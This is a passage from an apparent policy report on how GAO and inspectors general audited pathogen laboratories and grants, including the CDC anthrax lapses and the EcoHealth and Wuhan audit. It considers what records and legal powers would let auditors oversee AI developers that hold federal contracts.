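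GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) covered pathogen research more broadly, at the four HHS agencies that fund or conduct it. These agencies could refuse to fund or conduct work whose risks could not be reduced. The report found that HHS did not always publish key facts about its risk reviews. HHS told other federal bodies how many projects involved certain higher-risk pathogens and described the risks and precautions, but did not share this information more widely. Some HHS officials told GAO that they favored publishing general information about the reviews.

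GAO also asked what gain-of-function research had achieved. It wrote its own broad definition, because federal definitions had kept changing, and searched for literature from 2019 to 2024. It found 11 relevant sources, seven of them commentaries, and added seven policy reports and its expert interviews. GAO concluded that the research had advanced knowledge of how pathogens infect people and cause disease. It found broad agreement that the research can be dangerous, but not on how far it had led directly to vaccines or treatments. Because so many of the sources were commentaries, the review is better evidence about the state of the debate than about the research's benefits.

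Another recent GAO review, numbered GAO-26-107338, compared countries' written rules but not how they enforced them.

### Work that nobody watched

GAO saw very little of how scientists carried out experiments. The 2008 investigators stopped at the entrances to the laboratory buildings. For its 2016 policy review, GAO visited three sites but did not examine whether laboratories complied with the select agent regulations. In 2026 GAO looked at HHS's procedures up to the point where an agency awards a grant or approves its own project, so the review could not show whether researchers later took the precautions they had promised.

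The incident review gave the closest view of daily practice, but it depended on someone noticing a failure and reporting it, which took more than a decade at Dugway. An Army investigation found that managers there had allowed complacency, that staff did not always follow the rules, and that the irradiation equipment had malfunctioned several times. An auditor who had read only Dugway's written procedures could easily have missed these problems.

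GAO also could not assume that the regulator had watched the laboratories' work. The Federal Select Agent Program told GAO that it did not verify laboratories' procedures because it considered that the laboratories' responsibility. Its policy was to inspect each laboratory at renewal every three years and at least once in between, and it aimed to visit level 4 laboratories annually. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission permanently stations at least two inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant, who visit control rooms, read logbooks and observe tests and repairs every day.

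## What inspectors general found, and how they follow federal money into private organizations

GAO concentrated on the agencies that oversaw laboratories, while inspectors general also sent auditors into the laboratories, including private ones, to check inventories, door logs and training records. The select agent regulations let the HHS inspector general investigate any registered laboratory, public or private, and fine it for violations.

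### Universities and private laboratories

In 2002 the HHS inspector general examined 11 universities and found serious weaknesses in select agent security at all of them. Stricter federal rules took full effect in November 2003, and auditors then tested whether laboratories followed them. The inspector general's *Summary Report on Universities' Compliance With Select Agent Regulations* (2006) covered 15 universities. Its *Summary Report on State, Local, Private, and Commercial Laboratories' Compliance With Select Agent Regulations* (2008) covered eight other laboratories.

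The auditors toured laboratories, interviewed scientists and tested some security procedures. At the universities, they also checked inventory records for more than 50 select agents and the files of 344 people approved to handle them.

| Area of weakness | 15 universities | 8 other laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory or access records | 8 | 4 |
| Control of access | 6 | 3 |
| Security plan | 6 | 5 |
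| Training | 3 | 4 |
| Emergency response plan | 3 | 3 |
| At least one of these | 11 (73 percent) | 8 (100 percent) |

The samples are small, and neither report describes a random selection, so the table can't show that private laboratories were worse than universities. It also gives minor and serious lapses the same weight. Some laboratories had only failed to record when people entered a room, but one university said it could not verify its inventory because it had nobody qualified to do so safely. In another case, a select agent meant for one of the eight laboratories arrived at the loading dock of an unrelated organization next door. Someone there carried the package over and handed it to a laboratory employee, though neither person had approval to handle select agents.

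CDC said the university findings generally matched those of its own inspections. It was slower to close the other cases, and six months after the last of the eight reports it had not formally resolved any of the recommendations. Three of the eight laboratories eventually gave up their registrations, one after CDC referred it for possible penalties.

The inspector general sent the full reports only to CDC and the laboratory concerned, and published summaries that did not name the laboratories. The same arrangement could work for an audit of an AI developer's security, because a detailed public report might help an attacker.

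### The Department of Agriculture's side of the program

The Department of Agriculture (USDA) Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Implementation of the Select Agent or Toxin Regulations* (2006) found that none of the 10 registered sites that auditors visited fully complied with the rules. APHIS, which runs the department's half of the program, had already inspected nine of the sites, and CDC had inspected the tenth, but those inspections had seldom identified the problems.

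At one site, the security plan described guarded gates and a perimeter fence that did not exist, because the owner had reused another facility's plan. An APHIS checklist from October 2003 nevertheless recorded that the plan was based on an assessment specific to that site. Another laboratory kept vials of exotic Newcastle disease, which kills poultry, in a freezer in an area open to unauthorized people. Laboratories complained that APHIS had given them too little guidance and reviewed their plans too slowly. The auditors accepted that this might explain some of the failures, but blamed many on the laboratories.

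During the same round of visits, the USDA Office of Inspector General found that a private research facility had twice exported highly pathogenic avian influenza to Hong Kong without the required Department of Commerce license. APHIS officials said that USDA had no authority over exports. APHIS had also not worked with Commerce on the licensing rules, so its inspectors would have had little reason to look for the violation.

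Six years later, the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Follow Up on APHIS' Implementation of the Select Agent or Toxin Regulations* (2012) reported progress and new lapses. Auditors examined seven of 59 registered organizations. Four had let people with expired security clearances into areas containing select agents, and all seven had gaps in staff training or training records. APHIS had also failed to detect a transfer of the bacteria that cause anthrax and plague to an unregistered facility. APHIS agreed with only three of the 12 recommendations. It also complained that some of the report's language was unduly alarming, and the inspector general softened some of it.

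The pandemic limited the next audit, the USDA Office of Inspector General's *Controls Over Select Agents* (2021). Auditors had selected 10 of the 34 organizations registered with APHIS but could visit only one. They compared one laboratory's records with the federal database and found 15 strains missing from the database and 23 missing from the laboratory's records. They also found that inspectors could mark a requirement as passed without recording any evidence.

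The inspector general and APHIS disagreed mainly about the meaning of "loss." APHIS's guidance defined it as a failure to account for a select agent. Between 2017 and 2019, seven organizations sent APHIS 16 notices that the inspector general thought met this definition. Most were sent after an organization found vials it had not known it had. APHIS left all 16 out of its reports to Congress, arguing that they were discoveries because the material had been found. For 2019 it reported no losses, while the auditors counted 12. None of the 16 cases endangered public or agricultural health, but Congress could not see how often laboratories had failed to keep track of their pathogens. A law requiring AI developers to report "incidents" would need a definition that settled such questions in advance.

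### Federal and military laboratories

According to the Federal Select Agent Program's *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions*, CDC's half of the program refers cases to the HHS inspector general for civil penalties, while APHIS refers its cases to its own enforcement staff. Either agency can also refer a case to the FBI.

The HHS inspector general had decided not to fine federal laboratories, so the office sent only violation letters to Dugway, the Army site that had shipped live anthrax, telling it to review its policies and correct its practices. In April 2016, an official from the office told a House subcommittee that it had investigated 16 cases involving federal laboratories since 2002 and that some of the laboratories were repeat offenders, according to Federal News Network.

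### Following a grant to Wuhan

In May 2014 NIH awarded a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a nonprofit research organization in New York, to study the risk of new coronaviruses emerging from bats. EcoHealth paid the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China to do part of the work under a subaward, an agreement that passes grant money to another organization. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *The National Institutes of Health and EcoHealth Alliance Did Not Effectively Monitor Awards and Subawards* (2023) examined this grant and two later ones. The three grants totaled about $8.0 million, including $1.8 million in subawards to eight organizations.

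The grant required EcoHealth to follow the federal biosafety manual and pass its obligations on to Wuhan. In 2016 NIH added a special condition for viruses made by combining parts of different coronaviruses. If one grew more than ten times as well as the strain it came from, EcoHealth had to stop the experiments and tell NIH. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum* (2025) shows that NIH accidentally left this condition out of its 2017 grant notice. The version NIH restored in 2018 required immediate notification.

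A federal regulation, 45 CFR 75.364, gave NIH, the inspector general and EcoHealth the right to see any record pertinent to the grant. EcoHealth's agreements with its subrecipients also let it audit their records of the work. On paper, the government could therefore trace its money to laboratory notebooks in Wuhan.

The auditors interviewed officials at NIH and EcoHealth, read their correspondence and checked 150 transactions worth about $2.6 million. They also looked at NIH's online reporting system to find out why EcoHealth's progress report for the grant's fifth year was late. EcoHealth said it had tried to submit the report in July 2019 but the system had locked it out. The auditors confirmed that EcoHealth had started the report that month, but found no evidence that it had told NIH about trouble with the system. EcoHealth submitted the report in August 2021, nearly two years after the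 deadline. Department policy required NIH to follow up within 30 days of a missed deadline, but NIH did not ask for the report until July 2021.

After reading EcoHealth's report, NIH concluded that a virus had probably exceeded the growth limit. EcoHealth replied that it had already described the experiment in the previous year's report. NIH did not accept an annual report as immediate notification. The auditors agreed with NIH, but found that NIH had never clearly explained what "immediate" meant.

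In November 2021, NIH asked EcoHealth for Wuhan's original notebooks and electronic files to find out whether the two reports described the same experiment. EcoHealth had no copies, so it forwarded the request to Wuhan, but received nothing. NIH asked again in January 2022, with the same result. EcoHealth's staff had met Wuhan's staff at least 20 times between 2014 and 2019, and could have asked for copies while the two were still cooperating.

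The inspector general partly blamed government-wide rules that leave the main grantee to monitor its subrecipients. That monitoring works only if a foreign subrecipient cooperates. An agency could rely less on that cooperation by requiring the grantee to collect key records as the work proceeds and keep them in the United States. The same requirement could apply to an AI developer that has a contractor abroad test its models.

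The audit did not assess the science and contains no evidence about the origin of COVID-19. NIH told the auditors that it did not believe either experiment was connected to the pandemic.

The auditors questioned $89,171, about 1 percent of the value of the three grants, although they had tested only a sample of the spending. About half was for salaries and bonuses. Wuhan had charged overhead at 11 percent when the limit was 8 percent, and one hotel bill included a $5 alcoholic drink. EcoHealth said it had repaid the full amount, but it disputed some of the findings and said NIH owed it about $74,500 for other costs. The problem with the notebooks mattered far more, and a purely financial audit would have missed it.

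NIH also made mistakes. In April 2020 it terminated the original grant "for convenience," which was not a valid ground under the regulations, and did not tell EcoHealth how to appeal. It had to reinstate the grant in July, but suspended it at the same time.

NIH ended the Wuhan Institute of Virology's subaward in August 2022, before the audit came out. The audit recommended that NIH consider referring the institute for debarment, a ban on receiving federal grants and contracts. In July 2023 HHS suspended the institute's access to federal funding. The reason was its failure to provide research records NIH had requested, a spokesperson told ABC News, according to Good Morning America. In September HHS debarred the institute for 10 years instead of the usual three, partly because officials could not communicate with it, according to the Washington Examiner's *HHS pulls all federal funding from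 Wuhan Institute of Virology*.

HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. HHS's *Notice of Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) then excluded it from federal funding through May 14, 2029. Besides the audit, HHS relied on NIH's letters, an analysis of the reporting system's logs and the findings of a House subcommittee. Debarment is a severe penalty for a nonprofit that depends heavily on government money, but an AI developer with mostly private customers would have less to lose.

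The problem extended beyond EcoHealth. The Washington Times (2023) reported that a later audit found NIH had not received 81 of the 109 annual audit reports required from foreign grantees.

### The inspector general's subpoena

Grant terms gave the auditors access to EcoHealth's records. If a grant has no such term, or an organization ignores it, an inspector general can issue a subpoena under 5 U.S.C. 406. The subpoena can require a private company or person to hand over documents and data, in any form, that the inspector general needs for the office's duties. If the recipient refuses, the inspector general can ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. GAO's subpoena power is narrower.

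The main limit is that an inspector general's duties concern the programs and operations of one department. Decisions from two appeals courts show roughly where that limit lies. In *United States v. Westinghouse Electric* (1986), the court enforced a Defense Department inspector general's subpoena for a contractor's internal audit reports. In *Burlington Northern Railroad v. Office of Inspector General* (1993), the court refused to enforce the Railroad Retirement Board inspector general's subpoena for a railroad's records. The inspector general wanted them for routine checks on the taxes railroads owed, and the court held that this was regulatory work outside an inspector general's job.

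If the Defense Department bought an AI model and its inspector general audited whether officials had checked the model's safety, a court would probably enforce a subpoena for the developer's internal tests of that model. It would probably not enforce one for tests of an unreleased model with no connection to the department, however dangerous that model might be. A subpoena also would not solve the problem in Wuhan, because an American court has little practical power over records held by a Chinese institute.

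Most inspectors general can demand documents from a company but cannot force its employees to testify. The Defense Department's inspector general can do both.

### Employees who report problems

Auditors have to know what to ask for, and employees often know about a problem before auditors do. Officials at Texas A&M knew about the *Brucella* infection that CDC's inspectors and GAO's team both missed, and any of them could have exposed it with a call. Inspectors general run hotlines for such reports, and the select agent regulations require laboratories to give staff contact details for the HHS and USDA hotlines. Anyone can use an inspector general's hotline, including an employee of an AI company, but the office can generally investigate only if the report concerns its own department.

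Federal law also protects some private employees from retaliation. Under 41 U.S.C. 4712, a federal contractor, subcontractor or grantee may not fire, demote or otherwise punish an employee for disclosing any of the following:

- gross mismanagement of a federal contract or grant, or gross waste of federal money
- abuse of authority or a violation of law related to a federal contract or grant
- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety

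The employee must reasonably believe that the information is evidence of the problem and must take it to a recipient the law lists, such as an inspector general, GAO, a member of Congress, an official overseeing the contract, or a company manager responsible for dealing with misconduct. The law does not protect a disclosure to a journalist. An employee who suffers retaliation can complain to the department's inspector general, who investigates. The department's head can then order the company to reinstate the employee and pay compensation, and an employee who gets no relief can sue. The company can't make staff sign these rights away. A similar law, 10 U.S.C. 4701, covers Defense Department and NASA contractors.

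These laws can cover employees of an AI company that holds a federal contract. The clause on public danger may be the most useful to them because, unlike the others, it does not mention a contract or grant. An engineer who reported that a model gave workable instructions for making a pathogen would have a good argument for protection, even if the government had never bought that model. A general fear about future AI would probably not be specific enough.

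The civilian law, however, excludes some disclosures about intelligence work. It is also less clear whether either law covers a company whose only agreement is an "other transaction," a flexible arrangement that is not a standard procurement contract. The Defense Department used one for its $200 million agreement with OpenAI in June 2025. A developer with no federal contract or grant falls outside both laws.

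### Which inspectors general could reach AI developers

Four inspectors general have the clearest connections to frontier AI developers, through what their agencies buy or test.

| Inspector general | Connection to developers | What an audit could examine |
|---|---|---|
| Defense | Agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in 2025 | Whether the department tested the models and enforced its terms |
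| Commerce | The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models under voluntary agreements | How the center chose its tests and what it did with the results |
| Energy | National laboratories that use commercial models and help test them for nuclear risks | Whether the tests were sound and sensitive data stayed secure |
| General Services Administration | Government-wide purchasing deals for AI products since 2025 | What developers promised and whether officials checked |

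In each case the department would be the subject of the audit, and the company's records would be evidence. The Commerce inspector general could probably reach safety findings most directly, because the department's own center should already hold records of its tests. But a developer that disliked the audit could stop volunteering its models for testing. The Defense inspector general has stronger contract terms and can compel testimony, but the Secretary of Defense may block an audit or subpoena to protect certain national security information. The president can also remove any of the four, as President Trump did with more than a dozen inspectors general in January 2025.

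## Which recommendations were carried out and which were not

By December 2025, federal agencies had implemented 49 of the 58 recommendations (84 percent) that GAO had made over the past decade to strengthen the biosafety and biosecurity of pathogen research, according to a January 2026 GAO report. That figure excludes the main recommendation of GAO's 2009 review, which called for a single entity to evaluate high-containment laboratories across the government. GAO repeated that recommendation in 2023, but no one had implemented it by December 2025.

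### What counts as implemented

GAO's web page for each review gives the status of every recommendation. The figure of 58 recommendations matches the combined total for the five reviews in this table from 2016 onward. The table also includes two earlier reviews.

| Review | Recommendations | Implemented | Open | Closed without action GAO accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National oversight (2009) | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
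| Follow-up on national oversight (2013) | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Written policies at federal laboratories (2016) | 33 | 29 | 3 | 1 |
| Failed inactivation (2016) | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Federal Select Agent Program (2017) | 11 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| FDA laboratory safety (2020) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Enhanced potential pandemic pathogens (2023) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The last five rows show 11 unimplemented recommendations, two more than GAO's count. The latest event in the FDA entries is from May 2024, so those pages may be out of date. For the inactivation review, the table follows GAO's 2026 report, which does not list that review among those with outstanding recommendations. GAO counts a recommendation made to two departments as two, so the seven from 2009 are four distinct recommendations.

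The share of recommendations still open looks high for HHS. During the COVID-19 pandemic, The Hill's *Government watchdog faults HHS leadership for sustained public health crisis failures* reported that 72 of the 115 recommendations GAO had made to the department since fiscal year 2007 were still open. The comparison is rough because recent recommendations are more likely to be open.

GAO can also mark a recommendation "implemented" when it has prompted little change. In 2013 GAO made two milder requests, asking the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to ensure periodic assessments of the country's biodefense research needs and to examine whether laboratories needed national construction and operating standards. OSTP agreed with both, according to *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps*, a news item from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease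 center. About three months after the review, OSTP told GAO that it was already doing both, and GAO closed them as implemented. The working group that OSTP cited on standards dated from May 2012, before the review came out.

By law, HHS can waive select agent rules in a public health emergency for at most 60 days. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) recommended that CDC assess the risk of this limit and seek new legal authority if needed. CDC asked for the authority in June 2023, and GAO closed the recommendation. GAO was correct to close it, since it had asked for no more, but the closure doesn't mean that the law changed.

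One entry from 2009 looks like a mistake. GAO had asked both HHS and the Department of Agriculture to invest in better inventory technology to prevent insiders from misusing pathogens. It closed the recommendation to the Department of Agriculture as not implemented and the one to HHS as implemented, but the explanation for HHS describes a new definition of exposure and an anonymous hotline, neither of which is an inventory system.

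### What agencies adopted and what stalled

Agencies made most of the recommended changes to their own policies and records, though some took years. According to GAO, the Department of Homeland Security revised its biosafety policy in August 2016, five months after GAO's review of written policies. The Department of Agriculture did not finish revising its policy until September 2020. FDA's manual did not provide for annual reports of inspection results to the commissioner until May 2024.

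According to GAO, the Federal Select Agent Program carried out all 11 recommendations it received. The program wrote a procedure to stop CDC and APHIS from leading inspections of their own laboratories, commissioned an outside review of its independence, and began to schedule inspections using scores based on factors such as an organization's size, pathogens and past violations. GAO had not asked for a separate regulator, so CDC and the Department of Agriculture could comply and still own laboratories that the program regulates.

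HHS, Agriculture and Defense could each rewrite their own policies, but none could create the single entity GAO recommended to evaluate the others. The White House's national security staff sent no comments on the draft in 2009 and disagreed with the recommendation when they responded in 2012. GAO's 2023 version of the recommendation also covered privately funded research on pathogens with pandemic potential. The entity would probably need a new law to obtain records of that research from an unwilling company.

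Some departments may not act even when the White House asks them to. In 2017 the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued guidance on how departments should review experiments that enhance potential pandemic pathogens. According to the Congressional Research Service, only the Department of Health and Human Services developed such a review.

Some recommendations have stalled even though they need no new body or law. GAO's *Laboratory Safety* (2020) examined an office that FDA created in 2017 to oversee safety in all its laboratories. The laboratories belong to FDA's centers, whose directors outranked the safety office's director. The office could not inspect the laboratories without notice and depended on the centers for much of its money. GAO made five recommendations, including that FDA give the office enough authority and access and address the risk to its independence.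 In May 2024, FDA reported that the office had $5.6 million in direct appropriations and approval for another $1.79 million from a fund that the centers and another FDA office pay into. All five recommendations remain open on GAO's page.

HHS has also left open three 2016 recommendations to require that laboratory incidents and inspection results be reported to senior department officials. HHS has a council where its agencies can share this information, and in 2024 it added a voluntary incident reporting system for employees. But in April 2025 the council's charter still did not require any reporting. HHS could probably carry out the recommendations by adding a few sentences to a department policy.

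Recommendations seem to stall when they would let one office examine or overrule another that can refuse. This fits the recommendations about the single entity and FDA's safety office, and probably those about HHS's reporting rules. It explains less well the two open recommendations from 2023, under which HHS would define a phrase in its own policy and tell the public more about its reviews.

### How GAO applies pressure

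An agency's comment letter states whether it agrees with a recommendation, but agreement does not reliably predict what the agency will do. HHS agreed with all five FDA recommendations. The Department of Defense agreed to require reports to senior department officials on inspections of laboratories without select agents. In 2021, however, it said that laboratory commanders or directors would receive the results and that it planned no further action, so GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented.

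GAO's follow-up is more demanding because GAO usually asks for evidence. In July 2016 the Environmental Protection Agency told GAO that its high-containment laboratory would report inspection findings to senior officials within three weeks. GAO obtained an example of such a report in November 2017 and records of regular reports in September 2018. GAO can also label a recommendation a priority, as it did with the one asking FDA to settle what its safety office is responsible for.

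Hearings make officials answer questions in public. GAO testified to Congress about its review of written policies, its inactivation review and its audit of the Federal Select Agent Program. A hearing can also produce evidence quickly. In 2014, GAO visited CDC on July 8, less than five weeks after an anthrax accident there, and presented preliminary findings to a House subcommittee on July 16.

Congress can back a recommendation with money or a law. FDA's safety office, for example, would depend less on the centers if Congress funded it entirely. The Congressional Research Service's *Improved Oversight of Pathogen Research* raised the question of whether agencies would need more appropriations to carry out recent recommendations on pathogen research.

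Sometimes publicity may be enough, as with the two weak level 4 laboratories, which improved their security although CDC did little about GAO's recommendation.

### The CDC lapses of 2014

CDC had two serious lapses in 2014, after GAO had been warning about high-containment laboratories since 2007.

On June 5, a scientist at a CDC laboratory in Atlanta used a chemical method to extract proteins from eight pathogens, including anthrax. The method came from an equipment manufacturer, and nobody had tested whether it killed anthrax spores. After 10 minutes of treatment, the scientist put samples on plates to see whether anything would grow. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, so staff moved the rest of the material, which had stayed in the chemical all that time, to laboratories with less protection. They would normally have destroyed the plates then, but the sterilizing machine had technical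 problems, so they left the plates in the incubator. A week later, bacteria had grown on the anthrax plate. GAO's account suggests that CDC might never have discovered this growth if the machine had been working.

CDC recommended antibiotics for 81 staff and later concluded that only about half of them could have been exposed. Thomas Frieden, then CDC's director, told the House subcommittee that the chance of any exposure was very small, because later experiments suggested that 24 hours of treatment had probably killed the bacteria. But he also disclosed, in *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, that the same laboratory had sent live anthrax to two other laboratories in 2006. After live anthrax reached researchers at a children's hospital in Oakland in 2004, CDC published advice that laboratories should test supposedly dead anthrax both before shipping it and on arrival, but its own staff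 did not follow this advice.

In the other lapse, in March 2014, CDC's influenza laboratory accidentally contaminated a mild strain of bird flu with the dangerous H5N1 strain and shipped it to a Department of Agriculture laboratory. That laboratory discovered the problem in May and told its counterpart at CDC, but Frieden heard about it only in July. CDC found that the team had no approved protocol for the work and that poor understanding of the reporting rules contributed to the delay.

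Critics could reasonably say that seven years of audits had failed to prevent these accidents. GAO replied that its main warnings had gone unheeded and that the country still had no national strategy for these laboratories, no national standards and no agency responsible for their total risk. Frieden partly supported this view when he admitted that "the broader pattern of inadequate laboratory safety was not addressed effectively."

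GAO's reply is only partly convincing. The White House had rejected the single entity, but a count of laboratories or a building standard would not have stopped a scientist from using an untested chemical method. The most relevant 2009 recommendation asked HHS and the Department of Agriculture for a way to share lessons from accidents. GAO lists it as implemented because the departments set up a hotline in 2010, but a hotline lets staff report problems without telling other laboratories what went wrong. GAO did not review inactivation until after the 2014 and 2015 accidents.

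Better data could help show whether audits prevent accidents. Departments adopted GAO's 2016 recommendations at different times, so if the changes work, accident rates should have fallen earlier at Homeland Security than at Agriculture. Testing this would require counts of both procedures and accidents at each department. It would also have to allow for better reporting, which can raise the accident count even as laboratories become safer. This would be difficult now because, as the Congressional Research Service noted, reporting rules vary and no single repository holds all the incident data. It would be simpler to check, for each accident, whether an earlier recommendation addressed its cause and whether the agency had acted on it. Accidents that follow ignored recommendations would support GAO, while accidents that recur after full implementation would suggest that the recommendations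 don't work.

The accidents led to faster action than the audits had. By November 2015, CDC had reported implementing 91 recommendations from reviews of its lapses. The accidents and a dispute over earlier H5N1 experiments also led the White House in October 2014 to pause funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and coronaviruses. NIH's infectious disease institute sent 18 letters to 14 institutions about projects and contracts that it thought the pause covered.

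Press coverage added details missing from CDC's account and GAO's testimony. *U.S. inspectors find further anthrax violations, mishandling* (Begley and Morgan, 2014), a Reuters article, reported that keys had been left in supposedly locked refrigerators containing anthrax and that staff had used expired disinfectant. But these facts came from a government inspection document that lawmakers had released the day before. The unreported infection at Texas A&M had become public through a state freedom of information law. Such laws generally don't let outsiders demand records directly from a private company, so reporters covering an AI developer would depend more on employees and leaks.

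### The executive order, the new policy and the bills

In May 2025, a White House executive order on biological research directed the Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to strengthen oversight of federally funded gain-of-function research, replace a 2024 policy and arrange for a suspension of funding in the meantime. OSTP approved the replacement on July 20, 2026, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a page from HHS's preparedness agency, ASPR.

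The new policy bars federal support for "dangerous" gain-of-function research. Clemson University's *New U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) says the definition covers seven outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible or undermining vaccines. A government board will review proposals that might fall under the ban and advise the agency considering the funding. Implementation was due in mid-November 2026, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. ASM, the main professional society for American microbiologists, objected that the broad definitions would hinder work on infectious diseases. One of its officers argued for spending on safer facilities and training instead.

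The Risky Research Review Act, introduced in both chambers of Congress in March 2025 as S. 854 and H.R. 1864, would create a more powerful, independent board that would have to approve high-risk research before it could receive federal money. An earlier bill from Senator Rand Paul (U.S. Senate, 2024) would have established a Life Sciences Research Security Board. In January 2026 GAO still described the two 2025 bills as proposals. The board in the new policy and the one in the bills would both judge individual projects, so neither would do the job of the single entity GAO recommended.

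Private research remains largely outside these measures. The new policy provides only for an interagency working group to explore further action, including on privately funded work. Another Senate bill, S. 738, would deny federal research grants to institutions that conduct certain gain-of-function research. This might affect a university's privately funded experiments, but not companies that don't seek these grants. In August 2026, NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed extending the agency's biosafety guidelines from genetically engineered material to all biohazards, which could bring tuberculosis research at NIH-funded institutions under the guidelines.

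The government's new DNA screening policy, which is meant to keep dangerous genetic sequences out of the wrong hands, has the same gap. It covers only federal grantees, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* argues that Congress would have to extend it to everyone else.

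## What records GAO can demand from a company with federal contracts

GAO has a broad right to see federal agencies' records but only a narrow right to see a private company's. It can subpoena a company only for records that a law or an agreement already entitles it to examine. For an AI developer, the agreement is usually a federal contract, so GAO's access depends on what the government buys from the developer and on what terms.

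### The agency's own files

Under 31 U.S.C. § 716, GAO has a right to see any record that a federal agency holds, even if a company supplied it. An agency that buys an AI model might hold the developer's proposal, the signed agreement, invoices, test results and emails. GAO does not have to show that these records are closely connected to a particular contract.

Such files can reveal what an agency wanted from a company. The news site The Intercept sued to obtain records of the military's dealings with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, which Biddle reported on in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026). According to Biddle's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026), records from the same lawsuit showed that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates," meaning it would rarely decline a request.

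GAO could request the same files in an ordinary review. It could also see material that an agency would keep from the public as a trade secret, because section 716 makes no general exception for commercial secrets. GAO must protect a record as strictly as the agency does, and its staff face the same penalties for leaking it. But section 716 does not allow anyone to withhold information from Congress, so a developer's confidential test results could reach a committee.

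If an agency refuses to provide a record, the Comptroller General can write to its head, who has 20 days to respond. GAO can then report the refusal to the president, Congress and others, and can sue the agency 20 days after that. The president or the White House budget director can block the suit by certifying that the record falls under certain exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act, such as the one for internal deliberations, and that disclosing it is likely to impair the government's operations substantially. GAO seldom sues, and it lost its 2002 case against the Vice President.

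### When GAO can subpoena a company

GAO can subpoena a company's record only if GAO has access to it "by law or by agreement." The subpoena must identify the record and GAO's authority to inspect it. If the company refuses, GAO can ask a federal court to order it to comply, and the court can punish disobedience as contempt.

GAO can therefore use the subpoena only to enforce a right to records that it has from another source. If a committee asked GAO for a developer's tests of a model that no agency had bought, funded or regulated, GAO would probably have no legal authority to demand them.

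GAO also cannot sue or issue a subpoena for records about activities that the president designates as foreign intelligence or counterintelligence. Some military uses of AI could fall under this exception even when a contract gives GAO access to the records.

### The standard contract terms

Two nearly identical laws require federal contracts to give GAO access to contractors' records and employees. Section 3841 of title 10 of the U.S. Code covers defense contracts, and section 4706 of title 41 covers civilian ones. Both apply to contracts that an agency awards by any method except sealed bidding, which agencies are unlikely to use to buy AI. GAO may examine records of the contractor and its subcontractors that "directly pertain to" the contract and involve transactions relating to it. It may also interview current employees about those transactions.

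GAO's right to demand records does not apply to contracts at or below the simplified acquisition threshold, which has been $350,000 for most purchases since October 2025. The right ends three years after the final payment. The company also does not have to create or keep any record for GAO that it would not otherwise have, so GAO cannot get an incident log from a developer that does not log incidents.

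Agencies have wider audit rights when the price depends on the contractor's costs or hours. They can inspect the contractor's premises and audit its records, and whatever they collect becomes agency records that GAO can see. But these rights help little with AI, because agencies usually buy commercial software at a fixed price.

The government's purchasing rulebook, the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), turns the two laws into standard contract clauses. The clause for negotiated contracts, the FAR's *Audit and Records-Negotiation* (2020), gives GAO access to both records and interviews. A different clause applies to commercial products and services, roughly those a company also sells to the public. These would normally include subscriptions to ChatGPT or Claude.

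In 1995, officials noticed that a draft of new purchasing rules would leave many commercial contracts without a term giving GAO access to records, and a Federal Register proposal corrected the omission.

The Trump administration's rewrite of the FAR, which began in 2025, kept the GAO paragraph but moved it from clause 52.212-5(d) to clause 52.212-4(t), as the Department of Energy's *RFO Parts 12 and 52 Model Deviation Text* (2026) shows. A Federal Register notice, *Information Collection; Examination of Records by Comptroller General and Contract Audit* (2025), still described it under the old number in December 2025. The Department of Defense's *Class Deviation* (2026) required its contracting officers to use the rewritten commercial rules from February 1, 2026.

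Until formal rulemaking is complete, agencies are applying the rewrite through "class deviations," or authorized departures from the existing regulations, according to the FAR Council's proposed rule *Federal Acquisition Regulation* (2026). An auditor should therefore read the contract to see which version it contains.

Contracting officers can adapt much of the commercial clause to ordinary business practice, but the rewritten rules, *FAR Overhaul*, do not let them change the GAO paragraph. Only the agency head can waive it, and the two laws allow a waiver only for foreign contractors.

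The commercial clause is narrower than the laws it implements because it does not mention employee interviews or subcontractors. When an agency buys a model through a reseller or a cloud company, that company is the contractor, and the clause does not clearly cover the developer's records. GAO could argue that the laws themselves grant the access that the clause omits, but the government exempts commercial purchases from some procurement laws, so GAO could lose.

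### Other transaction agreements

The Defense Department can also pay for prototypes through agreements called "other transactions" instead of standard procurement contracts, and these have separate terms for GAO access. Under section 4022 of title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, an agreement that provides for total payments of more than $5 million must let GAO examine the records of any party and of any other entity that helps carry it out. A later release of the U.S. Code's *Title 10, Armed Forces* shows the same threshold.

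Section 4022 does not limit GAO to directly pertinent records, so its wording is much broader than that of an ordinary contract. But it has three exceptions:

- The clause is not required for a company that, in the year before the agreement, entered into no other agreement giving a government body audit access.
- If the company's only government agreements in that year were other transactions or cooperative agreements, which often fund joint research, GAO may see only the types of record that those agreements opened to the government.
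- The head of the contracting office may waive the clause on public interest grounds, but must first notify Congress and GAO and explain why.

The first two exceptions can also apply to one part of a company, so a new unit of an established contractor might qualify. Congress presumably wanted to attract companies that were new to government work. These exceptions may leave GAO with the least access to a developer when the government has just started to rely on it.

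GAO's right under these agreements also ends three years after the final payment. The right may not carry over when a successful prototype leads to a production agreement, because the department can award that agreement under other rules. An auditor should check whether the new agreement repeats the clause.

### Bowsher v. Merck

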